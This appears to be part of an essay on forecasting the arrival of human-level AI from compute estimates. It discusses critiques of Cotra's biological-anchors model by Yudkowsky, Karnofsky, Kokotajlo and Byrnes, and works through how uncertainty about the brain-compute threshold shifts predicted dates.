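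Yudkowsky's essay disputes that Cotra's estimate is even an upper bound. A defender might say that a new idea could bring AGI sooner, but compute would eventually be enough anyway. Yudkowsky argues that people who don't know how to build a mind could waste any amount of compute, so the estimate might be too low as easily as too high. Holden Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique concerns assumptions Cotra never made. On his reading, her report uses current methods to put limits on the date, without claiming that AGI will come from them.

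Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late. He had argued that if deep learning were going to take that long, researchers would find something better first. According to Astral Codex Ten, progress has so far come from deep learning itself, and faster than Cotra expected.

The trends that have held up best since 2020 are comparisons between machines. A forecaster could have extrapolated training compute and test scores without knowing anything about synapses. Brains supply only the threshold, which Yudkowsky attacks and which has the least evidence behind it. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo later recalled adjusting Cotra's inputs until they looked right to him and getting a median of about 2030. One objection was that if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, the intuition comes first and the parameters are chosen to fit it. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions,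 and he has credited it as the basis of his later forecasts. That is a good reason to build such models, but it doesn't make the threshold more trustworthy.

### Byrnes's much smaller budget

Steven Byrnes accepts the comparison with a human lifetime but thinks Cotra adjusted it in the wrong direction. He expects AGI to come from an algorithm like the one in the human cortex, which is much the same throughout the cortex and compact enough for the genome to specify. Nobody yet knows how that algorithm works, but he guesses that once somebody does, training a human-level system will take a thousandth of the compute that language models used in 2022, or about what one gaming chip can supply.

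Those two figures agree. A chip running at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a year performs 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute used to train PaLM in 2022. That is a little below the bottom of the human range.

He has three arguments for going so low:

- **Different data needs.** Cotra's thousandfold multiplier relies partly on how much data current networks need. A network that learned like a brain would presumably need about as much data as a brain does.
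- **Double counting.** Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is already an estimate for a computer, so it includes the cost of imitating neurons on chips. Byrnes estimates that a computer running at that rate might use 200 kilowatts, ten thousand times the brain's power. Multiplying again because human technology is inefficient would give 200 megawatts, for a loss he has already counted.
- **Shortcuts.** A program doesn't have to copy every neuron. Some circuits use about 30 neurons to produce a steady rhythm, which a programmer can replace with a single line that calculates a sine wave. Copying them cell by cell is like multiplying two numbers by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator.

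The second argument is a convincing objection to the part of the multiplier that comes from comparing human and natural technologies. The third shows that a saving is possible but not how large it is, because nobody knows how much of the cortex has a one-line equivalent. Memory is also a problem. If each of 10¹⁴ synapses needs one byte, the system needs 100 terabytes, about three thousand times what a top gaming card holds.

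Cotra's market argument, that someone would already have built a transformative model if it were so cheap, doesn't refute his view, because companies can't use an algorithm that nobody has discovered. To explain why nobody has discovered it, Byrnes compared it in 2025 to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had then found despite a million-dollar prize. He argued that a proof can be elegant in hindsight and still take a lot of work to discover. AI has since helped to prove the hypothesis and might help to find the algorithm too, but Byrnes doubts that language models will be more than useful tools in that search.

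Cheap experiments might help too. One commenter on Byrnes's essay estimated that 3 × 10²³ FLOP, perhaps a human lifetime's worth, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 in 2030. Many small groups could then test a brain-like algorithm at full scale. Byrnes once estimated that it would take perhaps three to six years to get from understanding the algorithm to a polished industrial version, based on the seven years from AlexNet to GPT-2.

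Byrnes's view and Cannell's can't both be right. A human-level system trained on a gaming chip would violate Cannell's constraint by more than three orders of magnitude. Byrnes would be wrong about language models if one founded a company and grew it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help.

### Two orders of magnitude, in years

The central estimate for a human brain is uncertain by two orders of magnitude in each direction. To see what that does to a date, suppose that with the algorithms of late 2026 a human-level system needs 10²⁸ FLOP, ten thousand times the central lifetime estimate, and that the largest run is still 5 × 10²⁶. Developers then need 20 times as much effective compute. At 10.7 times a year, the wait is

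log 20 ÷ log 10.7 ≈ 1.3 years,

which gives early 2028.

If the true threshold is a hundred times higher, at 10³⁰, developers need to increase compute by a factor of 2,000. That would take 3.2 years and move the forecast two years later, to early 2030. If the threshold is a hundred times lower, at 10²⁶, developers passed it in February 2025. Since no human-level system exists, something other than compute would then have to be missing, and the formula could not predict when such a system will arrive.

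The size of the delay depends on growth continuing. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that after 2027 to 2029 training compute will grow three to four times more slowly than now, at about the time when natural text runs out. The table shows how long a hundredfold error takes to make up under different assumptions, using a slowdown factor of 3.5:

| Assumption | Growth in effective compute per year | Years for a factor of 100 |
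|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's recent figures | 10.7× | 1.9 |
| Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts | 3.6× | 3.6 |
| Raw compute slows, algorithms don't | 4.3× | 3.1 |
| Both slow equally | 2.0× | 6.8 |

The last row is possible because researchers find better algorithms partly by running large experiments. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that a network of American data centres could support a training run of between 2 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP by the end of the decade. The 10³⁰ case fits within that range, since algorithmic progress would have cut the raw compute needed to about 3 × 10²⁸ by then. A much higher threshold would probably be reached only during the slower growth that *Slowdown After 2028* describes, when each further hundredfold error could add seven years instead of two.
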